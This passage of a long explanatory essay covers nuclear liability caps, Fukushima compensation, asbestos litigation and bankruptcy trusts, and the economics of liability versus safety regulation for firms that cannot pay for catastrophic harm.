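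The damage to the plant cost much more than the damage to the public. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost about $973 million. The NRC worried that another owner might be unable to afford such a cleanup, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to stabilize and decontaminate a damaged plant.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law made the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable even if it had not been negligent, and did not cap what it owed, so Fukushima is a rough test of what happens without a cap.

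TEPCO could not pay. Within months it accepted a rescue by the Japanese government, whose conditions included setting no upper limit on compensation. A new state-backed body gave it the money, using contributions from Japan's nuclear utilities and government bonds it could cash as needed. By July 2026 TEPCO had received 11.5 trillion yen in these grants, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). It had received only 0.19 trillion yen, less than 2% of the total, under the indemnity contract meant to cover such an accident.

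Japan created something like the American second layer only after the accident, with the state advancing much of the money. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) reports that victims had received about 11.55 trillion yen by April 2025, with almost two-thirds going to companies and sole proprietors.

Some evacuees are still in court. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported that an Osaka court ordered TEPCO in September 2026 to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of them. The court did not hold the government responsible, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers. TEPCO's shareholders also sued its former executives and won 13 trillion yen in 2022, far more than any individual could pay. A higher court overturned the award in 2025, finding that the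 executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami.

The American scheme would not have covered all the damage from Fukushima either. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the cap for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply once for each reactor. Media reports put the damage to the Japanese public at more than $90 billion.

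### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say that its cap on liability subsidizes nuclear power. They argue that an operator that will never pay the full cost of the worst accidents can buy less insurance than it otherwise would, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The public bears the remaining risk without being paid for it. The operator may also spend too little on preventing such accidents, a problem known as moral hazard.

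The subsidy is hard to measure because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of the damage that their most extreme accidents would do outside the plant, and these ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. At the top of that range, about $40 billion would fall above the cap. If such an accident has a one in 100,000 chance each year at a given reactor, the owner gets free cover worth about $400,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cover is worth $4 million a year, several times the actual premium.

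Supporters answer that without the cap there would be less insurance and possibly no nuclear industry. Every supplier would want its own policy, and insurers would have to divide a limited amount of cover among them. The pool says that the cap and the channelling of claims let its members commit as much cover as they can to a single policy for each site. The pool has an interest in the act and supplied much of the material on insurance in the NRC's report, but the argument seems right, if incomplete.

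The claim that the cap makes operators careless is weaker than it looks, because a utility that can't pay $50 billion is judgment-proof with or without a cap, as TEPCO was. Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller owners, and those with several reactors, might struggle to pay charges above $50 million a year. Abolishing the cap might make a large utility somewhat more careful by putting more of its assets at risk, but the utility still couldn't pay the full amount. The objection that the cap favors nuclear power over other sources of electricity is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how operators respond.

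Small reactors are the clearest case of a subsidy. Those below 100 megawatts are not part of the second layer, and the old $560 million cap still applies to them. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which together would produce as much electricity as some older large reactors. Under current rules, the whole plant would need a single liability policy of at most $74 million, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to $560 million. Doane thought the NRC could correct any unfairness by changing its own rules, without a new statute.

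### Three sets of inspectors

If liability gives a single owner so little reason to prevent the largest accidents, someone else has to check that the plant is safe. The insurance pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, has its own engineers, who inspect plants and recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful, as its *Engineering for Safety* describes. The pool also charges less for a plant with a good operating record. But a reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner can't do much about either once the plant is running.

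The pool puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve. After ten years it refunds part of the money, depending on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it returned about $53 million, or 92% of what it had set aside in 2008. This gives each owner a small stake in how carefully the others run their plants, though an owner who spends money on safety shares the resulting refund with everyone else.

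Even so, the pool's pricing was better than the government's. While the federal guarantee lasted, the government charged each plant a fee based only on its maximum power output. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that such a fee could have rewarded only one precaution, building a smaller reactor.

Insurers also focus their inspections on the losses they expect to pay for. Forbes (1980), an engineer at the pool, wrote that claims from workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the pool, and described inspections that concentrated on radiation protection. This was useful to the workers, but protecting them from routine exposure is different from preventing a meltdown.

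The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has more reason to worry about meltdowns. It covers damage to the plants, and the utilities own it, so they all lose money if one of them wrecks a reactor. According to the rating agency AM Best, it insures essentially all of the country's nuclear utility property, aims to hold enough money to cover two maximum losses, and promotes safer practices. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up a separate inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams include experienced staff from other plants, who can recognize poor practice that an outsider might miss.

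Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when a specialized insurer or a mutual covers a few firms against catastrophes. He has proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers. Nuclear power fits that description well, but it is very hard to say how much safety the insurers added, because the NRC also licensed and inspected every plant and could shut one down.

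The American response to Fukushima gives some idea of the roles of insurers, the regulator and the industry. One company left the insurance pool, but the pool's premiums and reserves did not change. The NRC required American plants to prepare for losing all power, as Fukushima had. The industry proposed keeping another set of backup equipment at every plant and more in Memphis and Phoenix, ready to send to a plant in trouble, and the NRC accepted the plan. In 2013 the NRC compared the American and Japanese rules in force at the time of the accident and found that Japan apparently had no regulatory guidance on tsunamis.

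## Asbestos, 1973 to today: liability that came after the harm

Congress decided who would pay for a nuclear accident before one had happened. By the time a court made asbestos manufacturers pay the workers who used their products, millions of people had already inhaled the fibers.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and builders, shipyards and carmakers used it in pipe insulation, cement and brakes. Inhaled fibers stay in the lungs and can cause scarring called asbestosis, lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that has few other known causes. These diseases typically take 10 to 45 years to appear, so a company could sell asbestos for decades before many of the people who handled it fell ill.

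### What the manufacturers knew

Life insurers noticed the danger early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned asbestos workers away. In 1924 an English doctor described asbestosis in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for 20 years. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and nearby states, wrote that the hazard was common medical knowledge by the mid-1930s.

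The long delay between exposure and disease also misled researchers. In 1945 a team that examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of them had worked in the trade for less than ten years, which is usually too short for the disease to show. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published a study of 1,522 insulation workers in the New York area. They found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in more than 90% of those with over 40 years' experience.

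Manufacturers also faced claims from their own workers. Anna Pirskowski sued her employer, Johns-Manville, in 1929, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, a page by Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims. Johns-Manville, then the largest asbestos company in the country, settled her claim and ten others in 1933 for $30,000 in total, and the claimants' lawyer promised not to bring any more. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of another manufacturer, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawyers for injured workers did not obtain Simpson's letters until 1977.

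### Clarence Borel's lawsuit

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers thought it dissolved in the lungs. He could not easily sue his employers, because workers' compensation pays injured workers fixed benefits without proof of fault in exchange for most of their right to sue the employer. Borel instead sued eleven manufacturers of the insulation. He died before the trial, and his widow took over the case.

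The evidence indicated that no manufacturer had warned insulation workers of the danger or tested its products' effects on them. The jury found most of the remaining defendants negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless, which defeated a negligence claim under Texas law at the time. He won on strict liability instead.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict. It reasoned that insulation could be useful enough to sell and still be unreasonably dangerous without a warning, because a worker has a right to decide whether to take the risk. It also held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and required it to follow the research and test its products. But a company had to warn only of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen, so this kind of strict liability was close to negligence.

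The case could have failed on causation, because Borel had used many companies' products over 33 years and no doctor could tell which fibers had made him ill. The court let the jury hold all the remaining manufacturers responsible, because each exposure could have added to the damage. The award was only $79,436, but thousands of other workers could now use much of the same evidence against the same companies.

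### Where $70 billion went

About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations, according to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005). Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Of that, $21 billion went to their own legal costs, $19 billion to the claimants' lawyers and other expenses, and the remaining $30 billion, or 42%, to the claimants. At least 73 companies that faced large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004.

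Many claimants had not yet noticed any symptoms. An X-ray can show scarring long before someone has trouble breathing, and in many states the deadline for suing could pass while the person still felt fine. Noncancer claims rose from about 80% of new claims in the 1980s to more than 90% by the late 1990s. Some courts responded by creating inactive dockets, which let people file in time but put their cases on hold until they got sicker. This saved money for people with cancer but left the others with nothing, even for medical checkups. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) noted more such efforts after the period that RAND studied.

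As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with weaker links to asbestos. RAND warned that this undermines deterrence, because executives who think verdicts have little to do with their conduct have no reason to change it.

### The Manville trust

Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its ordinary bills, but it faced about 16,500 suits and expected tens of thousands more. The filing halted the suits while the company reorganized. Under the court-approved plan, a trust took over all present and future asbestos claims and received about $2 billion in stock, debt, insurance money and cash. Manville stayed in business without the claims. Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001, and it now has more than $8 billion in annual sales.

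The plan relied on experts who told the bankruptcy court to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims by 2049. The trust began work in November 1988 and had received 132,670 claims by the end of 1989. By the end of 2001 it had received almost 539,000, according to its general counsel's statement to a Senate committee, *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (Austern, 2002).

Later forecasts were almost as bad. In 1993 the trust's forecasters expected 48,600 claims between 2002 and 2049. In 2001 they expected 1.4 million for the same period. They had based their models on how many people would fall ill. Austern suspected that many claimants were no longer following the expected path of getting sick, seeing a doctor and then finding a lawyer.

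The Manville trust at first paid claims in full but soon ran short of money, which left Manville in effect judgment-proof. By 2002 the trust was paying victims 5% of what it judged each claim to be worth, and Drugwatch, a consumer site, lists a rate of 5.1% for 2025. In 2024 the trust settled 13,572 claims for about $49.5 million, or roughly $3,650 each.

Congress wrote this kind of trust into bankruptcy law in 1994, and dozens of companies used it. Most trusts assign each disease a value, based on what the company used to pay in settlements, and pay a percentage of it. In RAND's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), the median listed value for mesothelioma was $126,000 and the median payment rate was 25%, with rates ranging from 1.1% to 100%. A trust at both medians would pay $31,500, and the claimant's lawyer would typically take about a quarter. Someone who worked with several companies'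 products can collect from several trusts, but the trusts do not publish what any one person receives in total, so it is hard to tell how well the trusts compensate people.

The asbestos trusts are at least cheap to run. At the largest trusts, about 95% of spending in 2008 went to claimants before their lawyers' fees, compared with 69% in litigation up to 2002. The 95% leaves out the cost of the bankruptcy itself. Inselbuch and Sackett (2015), in *A Critique Of RAND’s Three Reports On Asbestos Trusts And Asbestos Litigation*, objected that asbestos defendants and their insurers had paid for most of RAND's research on the trusts. That is a good reason to be cautious about RAND's conclusions, but these figures come mostly from the trusts' own published accounts.

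The 1994 law also requires 75% of current claimants to support a company's plan. Law firms with the most clients therefore have the most influence, which gives them another reason to sign up people who are barely ill.

### Two settlements that failed

A single settlement for everyone might have avoided much of this. In the early 1990s about 20 manufacturers negotiated one with leading plaintiffs' lawyers. It would have set payments according to disease and bound people who had not yet sued, including many who did not know they had ever inhaled asbestos.

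The Supreme Court rejected the settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). Sick people wanted large payments immediately, while healthy people needed the money to last for decades, and the Court held that one group of representatives could not fairly bargain for both. Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, it rejected a $1.5 billion settlement with one of the companies Borel had sued. Claimants could not opt out of that settlement, supposedly because there was too little money to pay everyone in full. Yet Fibreboard would have kept nearly all of its wealth and left its insurers to pay.

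Claims surged after these decisions, and 36 companies filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and mid-2004, as many as in the previous two decades combined. Congress considered a national compensation fund to replace the lawsuits. Companies, insurers and unions could not agree on its size or on who should qualify, and no bill passed.

### Insurance policies from the 1950s

Asbestos companies had bought ordinary liability insurance all along. Most of these policies covered any injury that occurred during the policy year, even if the victim sued much later, so an insurer could sell a policy in 1955, spend the premium, and receive a claim on it in 1985.

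Coverage therefore depended on when an asbestos injury "occurs". Some insurers said it was when the worker inhaled the fibers, and others said it was when the disease appeared. Their positions tended to depend on the years in which they had sold policies. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the injury continued from inhalation until the disease appeared, so every policy in force during that time applied. If a worker inhaled fibers in 1950 and fell ill in 1980, the manufacturer could claim on a policy from any year in between, and when it had used up one policy, it could turn to another. Other courts chose different rules, but under *Keene* a company could draw on decades of old insurance for a risk that its insurers had barely considered.

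A lot of the cost fell on Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors sell insurance. American insurers had bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) there. Many of the investors, known as Names, were wealthy individuals who had pledged everything they owned. Each year's group usually paid the next year's group to take over its unsettled claims, so someone who joined in the 1980s could have to pay claims on policies from the 1950s. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business for 1988 to 1992, and some Names were ruined. Asbestos was a major cause, along with American pollution claims, hurricanes and a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its older liabilities into a separate company, Equitas.

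Austern cited two actuarial firms that estimated eventual American losses at $250 billion and $275 billion. One expected insurance to cover about $150 billion and the other about $100 billion, assuming no insurer went bankrupt.

From the mid-1980s, insurers added asbestos exclusions to their standard policies and began selling more policies that cover only claims made during the policy year. These changes limited insurers' future losses but came far too late to make asbestos companies more careful. An insurer can charge more for a danger only if it expects claims from it. Liability insurers in the 1950s evidently did not expect asbestos claims, although life insurers had been refusing to cover asbestos workers for decades.

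### Dust limits and bans

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, before *Borel*. The agency's first asbestos limit, in 1971, was 12 fibers per cubic centimeter of air, averaged over eight hours. In 1972 it adopted a limit of 2 fibers, which manufacturers called technically infeasible, according to *OSHA's Asbestos Standard*, a page by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. OSHA lowered the limit to 0.2 fibers in 1986 (OSHA, 1986) and to 0.1 in 1994.

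Even under the current limit, a worker can inhale about a million fibers in a shift. In 1986 OSHA acknowledged that workers exposed at the new limit would still face significant risk, but it thought a lower limit was not feasible. OSHA estimated that exposure at the 1994 limit over a working lifetime would give 3.4 in every 1,000 workers a fatal cancer.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act and banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, which had also decided *Borel*, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court ruled that the evidence was insufficient and that the act required the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. EPA had not properly considered the dangers of substitutes or options short of a ban, such as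 warning labels. The judges also objected to the cost. By their reading of EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

The ban on new uses survived, as did bans on a few products, including flooring felt and some kinds of paper. Rothschild (2024) says the act was long considered a dead letter after the ruling because EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016.

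In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. The rule covers the asbestos filters used to make chlorine, as well as gaskets and vehicle brakes, with deadlines ranging from months to years. The Trump administration considered changing the rule, dropped the idea in July 2025 and then defended the rule in court. At a hearing in June 2026 a government lawyer argued that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical, according to ADAO (2026), a victims' group that wanted a stricter rule.

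On November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to EPA's asbestos ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It held that the industry associations, a union and the health groups had failed to prove in time that the rule injured them or their members. The ban remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* that in September the same court threw out EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. Gelman (2026) adds in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that asbestos already in place remains unregulated.

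Other countries banned asbestos much sooner. Iceland prohibited most uses in 1983. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. France's ban took effect in 1997. The European Union required its members to ban nearly all uses by 2005. Canada, which mined asbestos until 2011, did not ban it until 2018.

### Why Americans stopped using asbestos

American asbestos consumption peaked at about 803,000 metric tons in 1973, the year of the *Borel* ruling. It fell to about 359,000 tons in 1980 and 120,000 in 1986, an 85% drop that EPA's 1989 ban came too late to explain. Most of the money paid in lawsuits also came too late to explain the decline in the 1970s. The Cry Wolf Project dates the industry's collapse to a wave of litigation after OSHA cut its exposure limit to 0.1 fibers per cubic centimeter in 1994, but consumption was already a small fraction of its peak by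 then.

Still, a company can fear lawsuits before it has lost many. *Borel* gave manufacturers a strong reason to look for substitutes, and Simpson's letters made large punitive awards more likely. But during the same years, OSHA's early limits made asbestos more expensive to handle, EPA banned most spraying of asbestos onto buildings in 1973, and newspapers reported Selikoff's findings. The American consumption figures don't show how much each of these causes reduced asbestos use.

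France used about 150,000 tons of asbestos a year in the mid-1970s and about 35,000 in 1995, a drop of roughly three-quarters before its ban, with very few lawsuits against manufacturers. A large decline evidently did not require American-style litigation. But Japan, which also had few lawsuits, imported about 90% as much asbestos in 1988 as at its 1974 peak, so published research was not enough on its own to produce such a decline. American use fell faster than use in either country. Lawsuits probably account for some of the difference, though the three countries also had different rules and building methods.

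The case for bans is clearest for the last few uses of asbestos. Asbestos gaskets and replacement brakes were still legal in the United States in 2024, after half a century of lawsuits and dust limits. The European deadline for banning them had passed 19 years earlier.

Asbestos deaths lag far behind sales. Mesothelioma was killing about 2,000 Americans a year in 2003 (American Academy of Actuaries, 2003), three decades after consumption peaked. Britain, with about a fifth of the US population, had nearly as many deaths that year. A British builder who first inhaled asbestos in 1999, the year of the final ban, might not fall ill until the 2040s.

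## The economics of liability and regulation, 1970 to today

An economic theory explains much of why lawsuits worked better for cars than for nuclear power or asbestos. It also explains why a sensible, well-informed firm that is sure to be sued might still skip a cheap precaution against a catastrophe.

### Who can avoid the accident most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents, the cost of preventing them, and the cost of the courts and insurers that deal with them. Preventing every accident would not minimize that sum. A ban on cars, for example, would end car crashes, but few people would think that worth giving up cars.

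Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to compare the price of each precaution with the harm it prevents. The party who can avoid an accident most cheaply isn't always the one at fault. A driver who skids into a tree may be entirely to blame, but a carmaker can probably redesign a steering column for less than it would cost to train millions of people never to skid. Clarence Borel was also badly placed to protect himself, because he thought asbestos dust dissolved in his lungs, while the manufacturers could have read the medical journals and printed a warning.

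Sometimes nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is. Suppose a railroad could build a barrier at a crossing, or a trucking company could retrain its drivers, and neither knows what the other's precaution would cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that both will spend too little, because precautions by either one reduce the other's chance of having to pay. They find that an advance rule works better here.

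### Four factors

Even when it is clear who should bear the cost, either lawsuits or advance rules might be the better way to make that party careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984). Which works better depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

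Lawsuits work better than regulation when the people or firms creating a danger know more about it than officials do. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in the backyard and hits a neighbor's garage. No agency could know enough about every backyard tree to write a sensible rule for it. But officials sometimes know more, especially about pollution and health, where a firm may lack the medical or ecological expertise to judge the risk.

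Advance rules work better than liability when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or could expect to escape a lawsuit. Because a firm has to obey a rule before anyone gets hurt, its ability to pay and its victims' ability to sue matter less. Suing can be hard when the cause of harm is unclear, as with lung cancer that might come from someone's workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some diseases also take decades to appear, and some kinds of pollution harm each victim so little that nobody bothers to sue.

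Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that have happened, while inspectors also have to visit firms that would never have hurt anyone.

For carmakers, most of these factors favor lawsuits over regulation. Carmakers know their own designs and can usually pay damages, and people hurt in a crash know it at once. The exception may be administrative costs, because crashes are common. A separate trial over every missing seat belt, with experts on both sides, would cost far more than one rule requiring belts in every car. Many drivers, by contrast, could not pay for a serious injury they caused, which is one reason states make them buy insurance.

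For nuclear power, a utility's inability to pay for a major accident outweighs the other factors. A utility knows its own plant better than the NRC does, although the NRC can compare all the plants. A large release of radiation would be hard to hide, but a cancer that appeared 20 years later would be hard to trace to the release. There are so few reactors that inspecting them all costs little compared with a $20 billion accident.

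Asbestos was a poor fit for lawsuits in almost every way. The manufacturers did know more than their customers' workers, but officials could have learned a lot from published research. The diseases took decades to appear, victims could seldom tell which company's fibers had made them ill, and many of the companies ran out of money. The lawsuits were also very expensive.

Shavell suggested that societies had largely chosen sensibly between lawsuits and regulation, and he mentioned asbestos among the dangers well suited to regulation. That seems right as advice, but it is a much less convincing description of what the United States did about asbestos, because the rules were weak and came late. Shavell also warned that practice matched the theory only approximately and that interest groups influence the choice.

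### Why a firm may ignore its worst accident

Shavell examined the inability to pay more closely in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The basic result takes only a few lines to derive. Consider a firm under strict liability that wants to keep its own expected costs as low as possible. Let *p* be the probability of an accident in a given year, and *q* the chance that a court then holds the firm liable. The accident would do harm *h*, but a firm with assets *A* can't lose more than *A*. Each year the firm therefore expects to pay:

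*p* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *A*)

Now suppose a precaution costs *c* a year and lowers the probability from *p* to *p′*. The firm saves the difference between its old and new expected payments, so it buys the precaution only if:

*c* < (*p* − *p′*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *A*)

For society as a whole, the precaution is worth taking whenever *c* is less than (*p* − *p′*) × *h*, because the victims suffer the full harm whether or not anyone compensates them.

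Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and a court would be certain to hold the firm liable, but the firm has only $10 billion. A precaution costing $20 million a year would cut the annual probability of the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a fall of 0.00009. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $90 million a year, more than four times the cost. But the firm can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $0.9 million a year, and it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $222 billion, which is $20 million divided by 0.00009.

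The firm has even less reason to make the accident smaller. If a different precaution cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion but left the accident just as likely, the firm would gain nothing, because it would lose its $10 billion either way.

Negligence gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive than strict liability does. A court that understood the numbers would find it careless to skip a $20 million precaution that prevents $90 million of expected harm, so the firm would be liable for an accident only if it had skipped the precaution. Under strict liability, a firm that takes the precaution still faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of a ruinous judgment each year. Under negligence it faces no such chance, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by the full 1 in 10,000 times its assets, and the firm needs only $200 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile.

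A firm with $210 billion falls between the two thresholds. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $21 million a year in damages under either rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution pays only the $20 million it costs, so the firm takes it. Under strict liability, the firm would also expect to pay $2.1 million in damages, for a total of $22.1 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

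If the firm has a 50% chance of escaping suit, its expected payments halve and the assets it would need double:

| | Liability certain | 50% chance of escaping suit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain to a $10 billion firm, strict liability | $0.9 million | $0.45 million |
| Yearly gain to a $10 billion firm, negligence | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Assets needed, strict liability | $222 billion | $444 billion |
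| Assets needed, negligence | $200 billion | $400 billion |

The chance of escaping suit also weakens deterrence for firms that could pay in full. If the precaution cost $50 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but a firm with $1 trillion would gain only $45 million from it under strict liability and would not take it. A court could correct this by doubling the damages whenever it held such a firm liable, provided the firm could pay the doubled amount. Doubling would not affect the $10 billion firm, because the ordinary award would already take everything it had. Punitive damages after a catastrophe therefore add no deterrence for a firm that compensatory damages would already bankrupt.

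The advantage of negligence over strict liability is also less secure than the table suggests. A court has to work out after the accident which precaution the firm should have taken, and for a new technology there may be no agreed answer. Shavell also assumed that care takes effort rather than money. When a firm spends money on safety, victims can no longer collect that money, so precautions are effectively a little cheaper for a firm that an accident would bankrupt. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. The effect is trivial when the accident is this unlikely. Under strict liability, a 1 in 100,000 chance that victims would have taken the $20 million anyway makes the precaution effectively $200 a year cheaper for the firm.

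A firm that can't pay may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Without the precaution, the firm in the example imposes an expected $100 million of harm on other people each year. Its own expected loss is $1 million, so it will stay in business for any profit above that. Even with the precaution, the remaining expected harm is $10 million a year. A firm that meets the negligence standard pays none of it. The same is true of a firm that obeys an advance rule, unless it is also strictly liable.

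### Making the firm insure

One possible solution is to require the firm to insure against the full harm, since it won't do so voluntarily. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. Even the cheaper policy costs ten times what the firm expects to lose by going uninsured, because almost all of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear.

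If the law requires the firm to buy insurance, the result depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. An insurer that can check will charge $10 million for a firm that has taken the precaution and $100 million for one that hasn't, so the firm will spend $20 million on it to save $90 million in premiums. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same either way, so the firm has no reason to spend the $20 million.

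The firm could even become less careful, because its own $10 billion is no longer at risk. Without insurance, it would have bought similar precautions if they cost less than $0.9 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when they can't. This also assumes that someone will sell a $1 trillion policy, when even the largest liability policies seem to be far smaller.

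Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets. That would keep out the firms least able to pay, but it would also exclude some that ought to be in business. Shavell describes a chemical plant whose worst accident would cost several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude people who would be willing to pay $100,000 for the risk they create.

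Another option is to make parent companies or shareholders liable, which also makes it harder for a company to shield its assets by moving its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary. Lawmakers can also threaten managers with prison, which may deter people who have little money to lose. The most direct solution is an advance rule that requires the $20 million precaution. Such a rule works even if the firm has almost no assets, but only if the agency knows which precaution to require.

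### Using lawsuits and rules together

American law rarely relies on lawsuits or regulation alone. Drug companies must test a new drug before they can sell it, and patients can still sue over its side effects. Economists used to treat lawsuits and regulation as alternatives and usually recommended whichever was cheaper to run. For a long time they had no good explanation for using both.

Shavell gave a numerical example. Some firms would do only $10,000 of harm in an accident and others as much as $100,000, but the agency can't tell which are which, so it has to set one standard for all of them. If nobody could sue, the best standard would make every firm spend $86.12 on care. That is the right amount for a firm that would do $55,000 of harm, but too much for firms that would do less and too little for firms that would do more.

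If victims can also sue, and each firm has $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a suit after an accident, liability alone makes most firms spend more than $70 on safety. The agency can therefore lower its standard to $70, which affects only the few firms whose accidents would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If the firms have $70,000 and a 65% chance of facing a suit, the best standard rises to $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12, and lawsuits no longer add anything. The less a firm expects to pay in damages, the more safety depends on regulation, and for the $10 billion firm in the earlier example it would depend almost entirely on regulation.

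Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that there can be a case for using both liability and regulation even if every firm can pay damages and every victim sues. They looked at negligence, where a firm has to guess what a court will later count as reasonable care. Suppose a maker of pressure cookers is almost certain that a court would expect a $4 locking pin. It may fit a $5 pin to be safe, since the extra dollar nearly removes its chance of losing a lawsuit. But if a court might expect anything from a warning label to a $30 redesign, an extra dollar barely changes that chance. The company also has a fair chance of avoiding liability however little it spends, so it may well spend too little. A 1987 version of the paper gave car crashes as an example of a harm with a well-understood standard, and genetic engineering as a technology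 with a very uncertain one.

A minimum rule makes firms more careful in this model, which helps if they were careless and does harm if they were already too careful. The model also implies that the agency should set the minimum below the ideal level of care. Firms expect courts to require at least as much care as the rule does, and quite possibly more, so they exceed the rule, and a rule set at the ideal level would make them too careful. American courts treat most federal car standards in much this way. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, filled a gap in the proof by adding an assumption.

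If nobody could win a lawsuit, a rule has to require the full ideal level of care, because lawsuits won't make up for a lenient one. Kolstad and colleagues thought lawsuits might fail in this way when a harm is so new that its effects are unclear, though people suspect they could be catastrophic. But an agency is also least likely to know the ideal level when a danger is new and poorly understood.

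D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, make a separate argument for using liability and regulation together when money can't fully compensate the victim, as with death or very serious injury.

There is also a case for replacing lawsuits with rules, because courts make mistakes. A firm that might lose a large judgment despite doing everything right may decide not to enter the business. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that if the business is worth more to society than to the firm, a government can gain by setting safety standards in advance and limiting the liability of firms that meet them. Sometimes that should mean full preemption of tort claims, and sometimes only smaller penalties. Their argument is strongest for useful products that firms hesitate to sell, and much weaker for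 a firm like the one in the trillion-dollar example, which already ignores about 99% of the harm it might do.

### Tests with oil wells and car insurance

The best direct evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from Texas. Many oil and gas drillers there are small companies, and one that contaminates land or water can go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to someone else. A 2001 law made drillers buy private insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers base the premium on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, so a careless company with little money pays the most.

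Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large drillers responded to the law. If the theory is right, the law should have changed small firms the most, because large firms already had enough assets at stake to care about the damage. Small firms did change the most. Their environmental results improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of that production. Some expensive drilling stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth.

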